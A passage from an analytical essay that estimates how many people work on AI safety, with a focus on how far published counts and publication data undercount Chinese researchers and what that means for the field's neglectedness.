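- Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance: 5

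The five Chinese entries add up to 45 FTEs, about 4% of the total and fewer than the 50 at the European AI Office alone. The figure for the China AI Safety and Development Association is especially uncertain. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the association as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and noted that little had been publicly reported about it.

Several readers thought the whole census was too low. One pointed out that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, apparently because he kept discovering people who had been in the field for some time. If that pattern continued, the reader suggested, the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than the current one, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from his assumption in the new count that every organisation had always been its present size,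 which inflates the early years. His reply weakens the reader's calculation, but the list may still be incomplete.

Another commenter objected that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. The list of possible employers in 80,000 Hours' China guide supports this. It names six academic labs in China that have done safety work, at Peking University, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Only the Peking University group is in the census. The guide also lists nine Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and 80,000 Hours believes most of them have done at least some safety work. None of them is in the census, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are.

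If each of the five missing labs had 10 FTEs, like the one at Peking University, the worldwide technical total would rise from 604 to 654, which would lower the value of one more researcher by about 8%. China's technical total would rise from 10 to 60, so omitting these labs distorts an estimate for China far more than an estimate for the world.

### Counting papers instead of people

Publication records give a very different picture. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning model to find research articles on AI safety. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* has these figures for English-language articles from 2019 to 2024:

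| | Articles | Share of world total | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |

China's share of articles is about seven times its share of technical workers in the census. If the census had listed Chinese researchers in proportion to China's share of articles, it would have included about 80 instead of 10. Neither Tsinghua University nor the Chinese Academy of Sciences has an entry in the census, although they published more of these articles than any other institution except Carnegie Mellon.

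But the comparison doesn't show that the census missed 70 people. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that it uses a very broad definition of safety and that its model sometimes picks up irrelevant articles. Many of the Chinese and American papers may have little to do with catastrophe. Georgia Tech, with 358 articles, is also missing from the census. Part of the gap therefore comes from which researchers describe their work as AI safety, not from language.

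The Observatory's data also have a language gap. They leave out articles published only in Chinese, so China's total is certainly too low, though nobody knows by how much. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), a study of science in general, warns that any international analysis limited to one language will be biased. It also estimates that 80% to 95% of academic publishing worldwide is in English, depending on the field. This limits the error in the worldwide total, but not necessarily in China's.

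This problem affects counts of a country's safety papers more than it affects safety's share of the country's AI papers. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported from an earlier edition of the data that 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. Leaving out Chinese-language papers biases the 1% only if safety makes up a different share of them than of the English ones. That could be the case if, for example, researchers write in Chinese to reach Chinese officials, but the difference would have to be large to explain a fivefold gap.

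### What published estimates do about China

The published estimates handle China in very different ways, and none of the worldwide ones gives a range for it:

| Estimate | Figure | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton, 2023 | 400 people worldwide | No separate figure |
| McAleese, 2025 | 1,100 FTEs worldwide | Five organisations with 45 FTEs |
| 80,000 Hours, profile of power-seeking AI | "A few thousand" people worldwide | No separate figure |
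| 80,000 Hours, China guide | Fewer than 100 people on China–Western coordination | Extrapolated from two Western organisations |
| Forum post | 10 to 20 people in China | A personal guess |

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, is the most open about uncertainty. He combined three methods, each starting from existing data or earlier estimates, and gave a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 around his figure of 400. The interval accounts for doubts about who counts as working on the problem, but he did not estimate how many Chinese organisations were missing, so it would cover them only by chance.

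80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites the census total of 1,100 but describes it as a likely undercount, because the census includes only organisations that call their work AI safety. Its own estimate is a few thousand people, though not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. The higher estimate is a sensible correction to the total, but it doesn't show where the missing workers are.

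The figure in the China guide has the weakest basis. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worked on AI governance worldwide and that less than a tenth of them were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. The estimate of less than a tenth is based on an October 2021 count at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, where 3 of 60 staff worked on China. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people out of 1,000. Both organisations are Western, so the sample doesn't cover people in Beijing or Shanghai who work on the same coordination from the Chinese side.

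The lowest figure comes from a forum post, *AI Safety in China*, unrelated to Concordia AI's newsletter of the same name. Its author guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in China, most of them expatriates. That may describe one circle of people fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with the labs in the 80,000 Hours guide.

Adding a range for China would not change the main conclusion of these estimates. If the census missed 500 FTEs there, more than ten times the number it found, the world total would rise from 1,100 to 1,600, and the value of one more worker would fall by about 31% under the 1/R formula. The field would still be smaller than a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which 80,000 Hours notes has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. 80,000 Hours has raised its own estimate from 1,100 to a few thousand, a larger change than the extra 500, and still considers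 the problem neglected. Hilton likewise thought that raising his estimate from 300 to 400 made no substantial difference to anyone's decisions.

Conclusions about where to work are much less robust. The same 500 workers would raise the Chinese total from 45 to 545 and make the problem look about a twelfth as neglected there. Someone deciding between a job in London and one in Shanghai could reasonably change their mind, even though the change in the world total hardly affects the case for working on AI risk.

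Uncertainty about China's score can also leave a close comparison between problems unresolved. In the invented example of political attention, suppose a funder would switch to another problem if A were above 7. For that to happen, China's score would have to exceed (7 − 5.6) / 0.3, or about 4.7. If specialists put the score between 3 and 7, the funder doesn't know which problem to choose and has a good reason to pay for better evidence on China. If the threshold were 9, A would stay below it whatever China's score, so the funder could decide without that evidence.
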